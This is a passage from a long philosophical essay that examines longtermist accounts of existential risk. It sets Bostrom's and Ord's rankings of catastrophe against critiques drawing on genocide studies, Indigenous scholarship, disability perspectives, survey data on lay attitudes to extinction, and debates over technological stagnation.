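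The ranking also affects where people give their time and money. Balwit acknowledges that many longtermist researchers encourage people to work on existential risks instead of smaller ones. They judge a problem by how important it is, how neglected it is, and how easily more work would make a difference. She calls the choice of whom to help one of the hardest that caring people face, and denies that anyone who makes it must stop worrying about everyone else. Bostrom was blunter in 2013, when he warned against frittering away scarce altruism on "feel-good projects". Torres quotes Peter Singer, who thought this was a harsh way to describe helping the global poor. A campaign to stop a genocide might score well on neglectedness, but if importance depends mainly on how many future lives are at stake, it will nearly always rank below work to prevent extinction.

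### Whether a vast future could license atrocity

Torres also makes the more serious charge that this way of thinking could justify mass killing. In one example, a person stands in front of two buttons. One saves a billion people from being electrocuted, and the other lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by a barely noticeable amount. Torres thinks Bostrom's calculations of future lives obviously favour the second button, and on Bostrom's larger estimates they do.

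In that example, the person lets people die but doesn't kill them. Torres credits a harder case to Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works on existential risk himself. The head of the CIA tells the American president that somewhere in Germany a lunatic is building a doomsday weapon and has one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, removing the danger has an expected value of

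10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives,

or ten billion, which is more than a hundred times the population of Germany. A president who took the arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in the country with nuclear weapons.

A defender can point out that the calculation is incomplete, because a nuclear attack on Germany would probably raise the risk of a civilisation-ending war by far more than one in a million. But this is the wrong sort of reason for sparing the Germans, because it would leave them with no protection if the president found a way to prevent the side effects.

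Torres traces the problem to the assumption that a life has the same value whether or not the person exists yet. Suppose Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in exactly a thousand years, and Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. Torres stipulates that both groups would have added the same amount of well-being to the world. If only total well-being matters, Joey and Suzy do equal harm, and anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should also be willing to torture Suzy. Torres thinks torturing her would be plainly wrong. Most people would surely agree, presumably because people have a claim not to be killed but no claim to be born.

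Many philosophers would say that rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of a better future, so the president may not bomb Germany even if the expected benefits outweigh the harm. Maxipok allows for such limits, because Bostrom recognises other moral ends and addresses the rule only to people who act "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". Balwit adds that Bostrom is not a consequentialist (someone who judges actions only by their results). Torres quoted him as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but cut the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Torres answers that the criticism applies to the view Bostrom sets out, regardless of who holds it.

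But recognising other moral ends is weaker than recognising rights. People can trade one end against another, and in Bostrom's sums the future is so large that it would outweigh any other end. A right has to rule out some options before anyone weighs outcomes, and his remark about other ends doesn't rule out any. Ord is clearer in *The Precipice*. He warns that when something immensely important is at stake, people feel entitled to do whatever it takes, and says that they must never give in to this temptation, because a single person who acted without integrity could stain the whole cause. That prohibition is firm, but his reason for it doesn't mention the victims.

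Balwit also objects that Torres reads academic philosophy as if it were advice for everyday life. Philosophers have spent decades discussing whether to push one man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, she points out, and nobody worries about letting them near real trolleys. Torres replies that existential-risk researchers want to change the world, have the ear of some of the most powerful people in it, and belong to a movement with $46.1 billion in committed funding. (A large part of that money was the fortune of the founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.)

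Torres has the stronger argument here. Bostrom published his 2013 paper in a policy journal, and his 2002 paper ends with recommendations. He argued there that states should be ready, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively against an existential threat, even if this meant violating another country's sovereignty. Governments have claimed the same right against much smaller dangers, so his recommendation falls far short of permitting massacre. But a government that adopted it would need to know its limits.

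*Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that existential-risk studies will recommend measures that do more harm than good. Many people have killed for the sake of a perfect future, and they were usually certain of their reasons. Rights protect people against leaders whether or not those leaders have weighed the harms and benefits correctly.

### Worlds that have already ended

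Some Indigenous writers object to the idea that the end of the world lies in the future. Whyte (2018), a Potawatomi scholar, makes this objection to stories of climate disaster in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, but it also applies to Bostrom. Much of what other people now dread, such as ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration, has already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonial rule. In the nineteenth century, many Potawatomi had to move from their homeland around the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate was different, and leave behind plants and animals they had known for generations. Whyte says that when a people loses access to a species that matters to them, the loss can be comparable to the species' extinction, even if it flourishes elsewhere.

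Whyte thinks his ancestors would have seen the present as dystopian science fiction. The Anishinaabe, the group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, have much less power to govern themselves or protect the land around them than they once had, and most citizens of the United States have never heard of them. He quotes Lawrence Gross, another Indigenous scholar, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse".

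The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro extend the claim to the whole hemisphere in their book *The Ends of the World*. For the native peoples of the Americas, they argue, the world ended five centuries ago, when Europeans arrived. Disease, war and forced labour killed the great majority of them. The survivors' descendants have lived in other people's world ever since, so Danowski and Viveiros de Castro think these descendants could teach everyone else something about living after the end of a world.

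Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, make a harsher criticism. They examine popular and influential writing on human extinction and global catastrophe, and ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They conclude that a concern with "securing white futures" motivates this writing, rather than a general concern with the future.

A claim about motives needs good evidence, and one of Mitchell and Chaudhury's main examples is poor. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested that underground refuges might help humanity survive a catastrophe. The survivors would be too few to run an industrial society, so he proposed to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would need the discipline to wait inside until it was safe to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour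 so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson replies that he meant to hire these people, much as a hiker might hire a guide, and asks how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. His reading is much more natural. "Stock" was an unfortunate verb because it is normally used for supplies, and he does value the foragers mainly as a way back to farming and industry, but neither amounts to proposing slavery.

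Whyte's argument depends on what counts as a world, not on anyone's motives. If a world is a way of life, with its own language, places and obligations, then many worlds have ended, even though the world in the sense of everything human has not. Gross's remark about surviving the apocalypse relies on this difference. Because some Potawatomi survived, their descendants can teach the language, look after the land and argue with the people who took it. After human extinction, nobody could do any of this. So the argument gives no reason to think extinction is less bad than Bostrom thinks it is.

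It does weaken his suggestion that nothing in people's experience has prepared them for such a catastrophe. No one has lived through extinction, but some peoples have lived through disasters that were terminal in his sense, because they could never again live as they had wished to. Their descendants can describe how it happened and what lasted. A researcher who wants to know how a society loses nearly everything could learn more from them than from people who have lived through a recession.

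### What genocide destroys besides lives

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer who lost dozens of relatives in the Holocaust, coined the word "genocide" in 1944. He meant a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, and he considered killing only one of the methods. An occupier might also ban the group's language in schools, close its places of worship, take its property or drive down its birth rate. The occupier would then impose its own way of life on whoever remained. When governments agreed on the United Nations Genocide Convention in 1948, they left out most of what Lemkin had said about culture, partly because some feared accusations over their own minorities. They kept the forcible transfer of children from one group to another.

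Lemkin thought the destruction of a people impoverishes everyone, because the world's culture consists of what its peoples create. In 1946, he asked readers to consider what would be missing if the peoples the Nazis had marked for destruction had never been able to contribute: the Bible and Spinoza from the Jews, Copernicus and Chopin from the Poles, Dvořák from the Czechs. Lemkin made this argument about the lost futures of peoples nearly forty years before Parfit made his about the lost future of the species. But if a people matters because it produces figures like Chopin, a small people that has produced none might seem to matter less, an implication Lemkin surely didn't intend. Colebrook's complaint about valuing lives by ability would then apply to whole nations.

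The American philosopher Claudia Card avoids this problem. In a 2003 essay, she argued that what distinguishes genocide from other mass murder is "social death", a term she took from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's work on slavery. Genocide destroys what Card calls social vitality, which comes from people's relationships with those around them and with earlier and later generations. These relationships give people an identity and much of the meaning of their lives. A woman who survives the murder of her people may live for another fifty years with nobody who speaks her language or knows the songs she grew up with. The dead are also harmed, because no community is left to bury them properly or mourn them. On Card's account, a government could commit genocide without killing anyone, for example by taking away all of a people's children and raising them as members of another group. The harm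 doesn't depend on whether a people has produced composers, so a people of two hundred fishermen has as much social vitality to lose as the Poles.

If Card is right, a genocide can involve harms that an extinction doesn't, even if the extinction is worse overall. Social death happens to the living, and if everyone on Earth died in the same instant, nobody would be left to suffer it. Genocide is also a wrong that some people do to others, which an extinction caused by an asteroid is not. Bostrom's table leaves out these differences, because in it a genocide is the same kind of event as an extinction but affects fewer people.

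### Whether a people has a future to lose

Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone can also be made for a people of 100,000. A massacre that kills all of them takes only a thousand more lives than one that kills 99,000. But a thousand survivors could bring up children in their own language, and in a few centuries there might be 100,000 of them again. If the loss of the future makes the last deaths so important for a species, it seems that it should do the same for a people. Bostrom's definition of "terminal" also suggests this, since it refers to the targets' potential to live as they aspire to.

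Bostrom's later classification makes this harder to see. In 2013, he extended the scale of scope from three steps to five by adding two above "global": "trans-generational", for risks that affect humanity for many generations, and "pan-generational", for those that affect all or almost all future generations. "Local" still covers a region or a distinct group, but a genocide can deprive such a group of all its future generations. It would rank near the bottom of the scale by the number of people it strikes but at the top by how long it lasts. Because Bostrom measures both on one scale, he has no place for a permanent harm to a small group.

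How much a people's lost future adds to the harm of genocide depends on what makes a future valuable. If what matters is total well-being, it may add very little. When neighbours settle the land and have as many children as the victims would have had, and those children are just as happy, the total recovers. Something like this happened in North America, where far more people live today than before the Europeans came. A strict utilitarian might therefore conclude that, apart from the suffering and deaths at the time, the destruction of several Native American nations did almost no lasting harm to the world. Most people would find this repellent. A utilitarian could reply that a greater variety of cultures makes later lives better, but then the wrong done to those nations would depend on how much other people would have benefited from their survival.

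If new settlers can make up for the loss of a people, then happier machines can make up for the loss of a species, as Shiller argues. Anyone who replies, as Panickssery does, that people may reasonably want their own kind to continue has to accept the same reply from the Potawatomi.

A people has a future to lose if what matters is a particular language, a body of stories or a project that one generation hands to the next. Whyte explains that the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both "ancestor" and "descendant", and describes a way of thinking in which people ask how their ancestors and descendants would judge what they are doing now. Balwit cites the Iroquois constitution's concern for future generations as a precursor of longtermism. Torres thinks the resemblance is superficial, and bets that the Iroquois would have laughed at anyone who worried about simulated minds that might never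 exist. Torres is probably right that the two differ. Someone who imagines a conversation with her great-grandchildren wants those particular people to exist, and would not accept an equal number of contented strangers in their place.

Extinction would still be a greater catastrophe than genocide, because it would end every people at once, along with about seven thousand living languages. But a genocide is enormous even compared with a loss several thousand times as great. It looks like a ripple only when compared with Bostrom's sum of all the lives that might one day exist.

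### How people compare near-extinction with extinction

Schubert and colleagues found that most members of the public do not make that comparison unless prompted. They adapted Parfit's question, replacing the deaths of 99% of people with 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of the world's people, and one that killed everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first and second or the second and third differed more. Those who chose the second and third found extinction "uniquely bad".

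Some participants read other versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people without killing anyone. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long future, free of war, crime and sadness, that humanity would enjoy if it survived. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

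| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good long future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers recruited the last group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media. Only 28 of its members answered the plain question in full, so the 86% figure is rough. The increase for sterilisation among Americans was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

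Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and therefore focus on the immediate deaths, which are almost as numerous in a near-extinction as in an extinction. This fits the results for sterilisation and zebras, where participants had less reason to think about people dying. The researchers also think that people neglect the long term. A one-paragraph reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, and participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold that view. The researchers suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought about it carefully. But the reminder also gave participants a hint of what the experimenters considered relevant, and even after reading it, half of the Britons and three fifths of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad.

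The version with the very good future is also hard to interpret because it was the only one to state that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. Some participants may have changed their answer because of the happy people who would never live, and others because of the lost knowledge and culture, a reaction Lemkin would have understood. The experiment can't separate these two reasons.

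The British results held up well in the American sample, except for the one on sterilisation, and the students showed the same pattern for the two versions they saw. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* compared extinction with the loss of a city rather than with near-extinction. The researchers asked 1,000 Americans how probable extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's very highest priority. Half of the participants first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% among the others, so thinking about the city apparently made extinction seem more serious. Yet when dividing limited resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education, this group gave extinction no higher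 priority than the others did.

In another of the surveys, Americans rated reasons for thinking extinction bad. The strongest were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two concern more than the immediate deaths, which suggests that people do care about such things when a survey lists them.

Neither team asked about genocide. The catastrophe in Schubert and colleagues' main question kills four fifths of humanity regardless of who they are. To test whether people share Lemkin's and Card's view, researchers would have to ask participants to compare a disaster that killed 100,000 people scattered across the world with one that killed all 100,000 members of a single people.

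## Whether a future without advanced technology is a failure

In Bostrom's classification, humanity could survive for as long as the Earth stays habitable and still suffer an existential catastrophe. He uses the term "permanent stagnation" for any future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, collapse and rebuild repeatedly until humans died out, or "plateau", with progress levelling off perhaps a little above where it is now but far below the maximum.

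That maximum is very high. Bostrom expects a technologically mature civilisation to be able to settle space with probes that copy themselves, redesign human biology and run conscious minds on computers. It only has to be able to do these things, so a society that knows how to build the probes but chooses not to is technologically mature, while one that never learned how has stagnated, even if the two look the same. Bostrom would still count the first society as a failure, which he calls a flawed realization, if it used its abilities so little that it produced only a small part of the value it could have.

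Bostrom thinks stagnation would be an enormous loss because it would prevent the long and fulfilling lives that mature technology could support. Such technology would get more value out of each unit of matter and energy. It would also make far more of both accessible, since almost all matter and energy lies beyond the Earth's neighbourhood.

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air to make a point about sustainability. A rocket can stay on the launch pad for years and drift through space for much longer, but in mid-air it burns fuel that will soon run out, and burning just enough to hover would only delay the crash. He thinks humanity should therefore aim for a path that leads somewhere safe, rather than for a condition it could keep up for a while. The comparison supports him only if the rocket cannot land. Rockets have landed upright since 2015, and a society might likewise deliberately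 reduce its consumption to a level it could maintain.

### A billion people for a billion years

Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time. They have vaccines, clean water, libraries and a way to deflect asteroids, but their technology never advances further. They treat one another fairly, enjoy their lives and die at about a hundred. If this goes on for a billion years, 10¹⁶ people will have lived, roughly a hundred thousand for every person born so far. Bostrom's conservative estimate of the number of future lives that extinction would prevent is also 10¹⁶.

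This future is a plateau, so it counts as permanent stagnation. Bostrom defines that class by "purely descriptive criteria", so a history can be classed as a catastrophe without considering how well its people live. This fits badly with his scale of severity, which rates existential risks as "crushing", meaning that they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life. Nobody in the example dies early or lives badly, and nothing need ever go wrong. Their lives are worse only than lives that other beings might have had.

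The verdict comes from the way Bostrom adds up lives, with each one counting in full however many there are. Measured against his larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, the simple world would achieve

10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁵² = 10⁻³⁶

of the possible value, or a trillionth of a trillionth of a trillionth. Leaving out minds in computers doesn't help much. Bostrom puts the number of years that biological humans could live across the reachable universe at 10³⁴ or more, which is 10³² lives, and the simple world would still achieve only 10⁻¹⁶ of that.

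Adding up lives in this way implies that people should accept extreme gambles. Suppose the billion people find a button that has some chance of bringing about the future with 10⁵² lives and otherwise kills everyone painlessly. Anyone who simply adds up lives should press it if the chance of success is greater than 10⁻³⁶. Hardly anyone would press it even if the chance were one in a thousand. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, describes a similar common-sense intuition about a "common-sense utopia", a free and happy society of a hundred billion people. The intuition is that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be better than having that utopia for certain. Unlike in the simple world, technology keeps improving in the utopia, but the intuition doesn't seem to depend on that.

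Other ways of adding up lives lead to different conclusions. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, compares several of them. The table applies the main ones and a simple average to the example.

| Way of adding up | What it measures | The simple world compared with 10⁵² lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total | All well-being | 10⁻³⁶ of the value, if the lives are equally good |
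| Average | Well-being per life | Equal, if the lives are equally good |
| Critical level | Well-being above a set level, minus any shortfall | Better, if only the lives in the larger future fall below the level |
| Bounded | All well-being, up to a ceiling | Nearly as good, if the ceiling is low |

On a bounded view, more good lives always make the world better, but by less and less. One simple formula for this gives a world of N good lives the value N ÷ (N + K), where the upper limit is 1 and K is the number of lives at which a world reaches half that limit. If K is 10¹⁵, the simple world achieves about 91% of the greatest possible value, and its people have little to gain from the button. If K is 10²⁰, it achieves about 0.01%. Whether the simple world is a triumph or a failure therefore depends on K, which can't be determined from how its people live.

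MacAskill and his colleagues doubt that a ceiling on value can keep such futures from counting as failures. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can only move the total a tiny distance along the curve. Any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so the view becomes simple addition again. A ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids this problem but creates others. For example, if good and bad things each have their own ceiling, one star system full of misery could spoil a civilisation that had filled 10²² others with happiness. These difficulties are serious, but a reasonable person might still rather accept them than press the button.

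MacAskill has since worked with the philosopher Christian Tarsney on a theory that makes variety valuable. In Forethought's *The Saturation View*, he compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, and further experiences much like it add less and less light. A billion years of almost identical villages would leave most of the wheel dark. The same number of people would light much more of it if they had thousands of languages and ways of life. But new kinds of mind might light regions that no human can reach, so the theory still gives people a reason to want advanced technology.

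### The techno-utopian approach

*Democratising Risk*, which first appeared in 2021, makes the most detailed case against counting such a future as a catastrophe. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote it from within the field, when Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They use "techno-utopian approach" to mean a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism, which holds that the far future can outweigh the needs of people alive today. They think Bostrom built all three into his definition when he made technological maturity the test of success.

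Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of those. Of the 760 members who answered the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Nobody seems to know how many people outside such groups share these views. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be true. But they argue that researchers who speak for humanity, and advise governments in its name, shouldn't rely on one unusual set of values when they may be wrong about morality.

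They object in particular that Bostrom classes both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a fair, sustainable society that lasts a billion years without advanced technology as existential catastrophes. They go too far when they suggest that this makes the two morally equivalent, because on Bostrom's own figures the simple society is better than extinction by 10¹⁶ lives. But the two do count equally under maxipok, his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Even as a rule of thumb, maxipok gives terrible advice here, because someone who followed it strictly would prefer a 1% chance of a good, technologically mature future, with a 99% chance of extinction, to the certainty of a billion good years.

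Cremer and Kemp also note that researchers in the field attribute most of this century's danger to new technologies, which suggests not building the worst of them. Yet under Bostrom's definition, giving up technological progress would itself be a catastrophe. They quote his remark that without technology "our chances of avoiding existential risk would therefore be nil", which he explains is a consequence of how he defined the term, not a forecast. They add that Toby Ord includes a humanity that has chosen to "completely renounce further technological progress" among his "desired dystopias", terrible futures that people want because an ideology or manipulation has corrupted their choices.

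Ord also makes the factual argument that if humanity stopped developing technology, some natural disaster would eventually destroy it. Cremer and Kemp say they have seen no convincing analysis of this, but their own figures partly support him. They report a best guess of between 0 and 0.05% per century for the risk of natural extinction. At 0.05%, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 140,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a billion. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to fall to about one in 14 million per century. So a simple world would need very good defences against asteroids and volcanic winters, or a lot of luck, to last that long. That doesn't mean it would need every other technology, and Cremer and Kemp see no reason why people couldn't develop such defences without "indulging in the entire range of dangerous inventions".

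### Separating survival from the choice of a future

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work. Scientists would study what might kill a large part or all of humanity, and how likely that is. Philosophers would separately study what makes extinction good or bad (extinction ethics) and which kinds of society are worth having (existential ethics). A transhumanist and a monk could then agree on the probability that an engineered virus will kill everyone without agreeing on what humanity is for. The division would also make a common reporting mistake less likely. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists keep reporting this as the chance of extinction, although it includes futures in which humanity survives.

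Under this division, the billion-year world would no longer appear on a list of risks, and people who think it a failure would have to argue for that openly. But governments would still face choices that involve both questions. Banning a line of research might make extinction less likely and also end any hope of much longer lives, and no scientist can say which of these should matter more.

Cremer and Kemp want these choices to be made through democratic deliberation. Assemblies of ordinary citizens would discuss which risks are worth taking and would have to approve policies to reduce risk. One reason is that everyone's future is at stake. Another is that, in mathematical work on problem-solving, a varied group can do better than a more uniform group whose members are individually more accurate. Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to act as a brake, since hardly any would sacrifice a billion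 living people for a tiny increase in the chance of an intergalactic civilisation. They point out that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures to cut emissions.

That record is encouraging but only partly fits this case. Climate change already harms the people in those assemblies, while technological stagnation might harm nobody who could ever attend one. Someone who thinks possible future people count will say the voters have a conflict of interest. Bostrom also expects deliberation to favour reducing existential risk. He is probably right about extinction, but he offers no evidence that people would feel the same about a plateau, which he also classes as an existential risk.

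### What disabled people know about survival

Deliberation helps most when it includes people who know things that the others don't. In the chapter *We Have to Include Everyone*, Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023), who are both disabled, argue that disabled people have such knowledge and that planners mostly think of them as people to rescue. Wells-Jensen, who is blind, once watched a school theatre class improvise a scene in which a fire breaks out while a character is with a blind companion. In every version, the blind character waited for help. In a real fire, the lights may fail and smoke may make it nearly impossible to see, so a blind person who is used to moving about without sight might be the best one to lead the others out.

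Survivors of a global catastrophe might need this kind of knowledge on a large scale. According to a rule of thumb, natural disasters injure about three people for every one they kill. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity at that ratio, a third of the survivors would be injured. At nine to one, a ratio often assumed for wars, all of them would be. Wells-Jensen and Beard warn that the real ratios vary a great deal. But even if only a third were injured, the survivors could hardly rebuild without tools and buildings that injured people could use. People who had lived with impairments for years would know most about designing them.

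Wells-Jensen and Beard also offer a different idea of progress. On the "medical model" of disability, a woman in a wheelchair can't enter a building because something is wrong with her body. On the "social model", she can't enter because somebody built stairs instead of a ramp. They apply the same distinction to enhancement, which can mean giving people greater innate abilities, as transhumanists hope to do, or more opportunities to use the abilities they have. Technological maturity measures productivity and control over nature, so it leaves out the second kind of improvement. The billion people in the example could spend centuries making their towns, schools and work open to everyone, which would be progress that Bostrom's classification doesn't count.

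This is not a reason to give up machines. Wells-Jensen and Beard want disabled people to take part in settling space, and point out that engineers first developed text-to-voice software and home automation for disabled users. A society that abandoned electricity would harm people who need ventilators. For the simple world to be good for everyone in it, its modest technology has to include tools like these.

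Much of their evidence is anecdotal, and they say there has been little research on these themes. They suspect that disabled people may be unusually good at forecasting, because living in a world designed for others teaches humility and realism, but they know of no study that has tested this. They also base part of their case on what they call "pragmatic calculation", the idea that a problem is more likely to be solved if more people work on it. That gives planners a reason to include a blind engineer, but much less reason to include someone too severely disabled to help with the work, whose claim to be included has to rest on something other than her usefulness.

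### Keeping options open

Defenders can reply that they aren't choosing a way of life for anyone. Bostrom argues that people who are unsure what is valuable should preserve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a very low level, which he calls existential security, and then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient and collective discussion of what its potential is. Only afterwards would it try to achieve that potential.

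Cremer and Kemp think this order is wrong, because nobody can protect humanity's potential without first knowing what it consists of. As they acknowledge, their objection is weaker for extinction, which rules out nearly everything anyone might want. The objection is much stronger for stagnation, because Ord classes a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe from the outset, and a person who values freedom or equality above wealth might reasonably ask why.

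MacAskill, who used to promote the long reflection with Ord, now treats it as one version of a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a society that doesn't know its final destination but is well placed to find and reach a good one, much as a teenager without a life plan can still see that an education will help. MacAskill lists things that would help a society "whatever futures people in that society are aiming towards". These include low levels of catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war, which almost everybody wants, but also material abundance and technological capability. He calls the list provisional, but a community that believes wealth corrupts people would say that material abundance is a contested ideal he has placed among neutral ones.

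A policy of keeping options open favours some ways of life over others. More powerful people have more options, so the policy favours growth in power. It allows a society to do without a technology for now but not to renounce it for ever, and for some people the commitment has to be permanent, as it does for a monk taking lifelong vows. Growth also closes options. If nobody has farmed with oxen for three generations, a village that wants to return to it will have no living harness-makers and only animals of the wrong breed.

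### Surviving and flourishing

In 2025 MacAskill argued that people who care about the long-term future should think less about survival alone. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) illustrates this with rough numbers. In its example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and if it survives, its future will be only 10% as good as it could feasibly be. Removing the whole risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill admits that improving the future may be much harder than ensuring survival, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

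If value simply adds up, this attention to quality favours a vast world over a small, humane one, contrary to what a critic might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. They recognise that this conclusion sounds strange but find it hard to escape.

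The same line of work has also produced a concession to the critics. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with a biological weapon. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural and moral diversity would make the future 5% worse forever. Without the government, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, and with it, 95%. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government. The figures are invented, but the example shows that someone who cares about the whole long-term future can have a reason to accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to preserve different ways of life.

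### A community that wants no part in growth

The Old Order Amish, who live mostly in the United States, decide together which inventions to admit, and judge each by how it would affect their community. Bostrom's definition gives nobody a reason to object to this, because it applies to humanity as a whole. A few hundred thousand people can refuse a technology without causing stagnation, provided that others go on developing it. The Amish even benefit from what others develop, since an asteroid defence would protect them too. But a definition that applies to humanity as a whole also gives nobody a reason to protect the Amish. If their neighbours absorbed them, humanity's potential would be almost unchanged, so the loss would count as only local, like the loss of peoples who have already disappeared.

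They would have a voice in Cremer and Kemp's assemblies and in Ord's long reflection, and might persuade others that something is wrong with endless growth. But democracy, as Cremer and Kemp define it, combines deliberation with a way of counting preferences, such as majority rule, so a small minority can take part in a fair discussion and still be outvoted by a majority that wants its land. MacAskill hopes for a society in which many moral outlooks can flourish. That would include the Amish, unless the promise of technological capability for everyone came with pressure to use it.

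Bargaining may better protect people who refuse advanced technology. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how much groups with very different moral views could achieve through compromise and trade. People who want a valley and people who want a galaxy have little to fight over, so each group could get nearly everything it hopes for. This wouldn't satisfy a community that objected to anyone settling space, but most people who refuse a technology ask only to be left alone.

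A bargain lasts only while the stronger side keeps it, though. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which groups divide space roughly in proportion to their power at the start of settlement, and people who have turned down every source of power would have little to bargain with. The authorities might also enter the valley to guard against danger. Bostrom thinks that some future threats may require each state to monitor "every significant group or individual within its territory", which would presumably include a community without computers. To be secure, the community would need a right to refuse that holds no matter how many future lives others expect to gain by overriding it. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill could all accept such a right, but none of their arguments provides it, so they would have to add it.

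## What is owed to non-human life

Unlike people who refuse advanced technology, other species can't argue for a right to be left alone. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists threats to "the biodiversity of Earth's ecosphere" among the global risks he calls endurable, together with moderate global warming and economic recessions. He means that humans could cope with them, not that they would be acceptable. He defines a global risk as one that affects "the whole of humankind (and our successors)", so the extinction of tigers would count only through its effects on people.

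Later in the paper, Bostrom leaves biodiversity loss off his list of ways humanity might suddenly die out, because he thinks it too unlikely to kill everyone. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the same conclusion. The post suggests that even the loss of 99% of all species would resemble a farming disaster, and that only a war or some other calamity could cause such a loss. This seems optimistic about farming, which depends on pollinators and soil organisms. But even if the forecast is right, it only covers what would happen to humans, who are one of several million species.

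Schuster and Woods complain that Bostrom considers animals and ecosystems only where they are relevant to human, and later posthuman, flourishing. That is true of his 2002 classification but a little unfair to his 2013 paper, where he allows in a footnote that a civilisation could fail by neglecting the suffering of wild animals. Greaves thinks human extinction would be far worse than the extinction of any other species, though she says she doesn't mean to belittle conservation. Intelligence is one of her reasons, even though she values it for the well-being it has made possible.

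### Animal extinctions and Indigenous peoples

Schuster and Woods told The Good Robot that very few existential-risk researchers mention animal extinctions, although studying them is an obvious way to learn how extinctions happen. They drew on Winona LaDuke, an Ojibwe writer and activist, for the claim that every animal extinction is connected with the oppression of people, especially Indigenous peoples.

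The buffalo are probably the clearest example. Tens of millions lived on the Great Plains in the early nineteenth century, but only about a thousand were left by 1889. Some US army officers welcomed the slaughter because people who could no longer hunt buffalo would have to move to reservations. Tikkun's *The Loss and Recovery of Relatives* describes the destruction of the buffalo together with that of the Lakota and other peoples whose way of life depended on them. It also recalls a warning to the Wintu of northern California that they would disappear if the salmon did. Further north, Lummi writers in Sierra Club's *Salmon and Orcas Are Being Managed Toward Extinction* believe officials are managing their nation to extinction in the same way as the salmon and killer whales.

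Theriault and Mitchell (2020) object to accounts of mass extinction in which humanity is a single victim. They think such accounts strengthen an old colonial belief that Indigenous peoples, like wolves and whales, were bound to die out.

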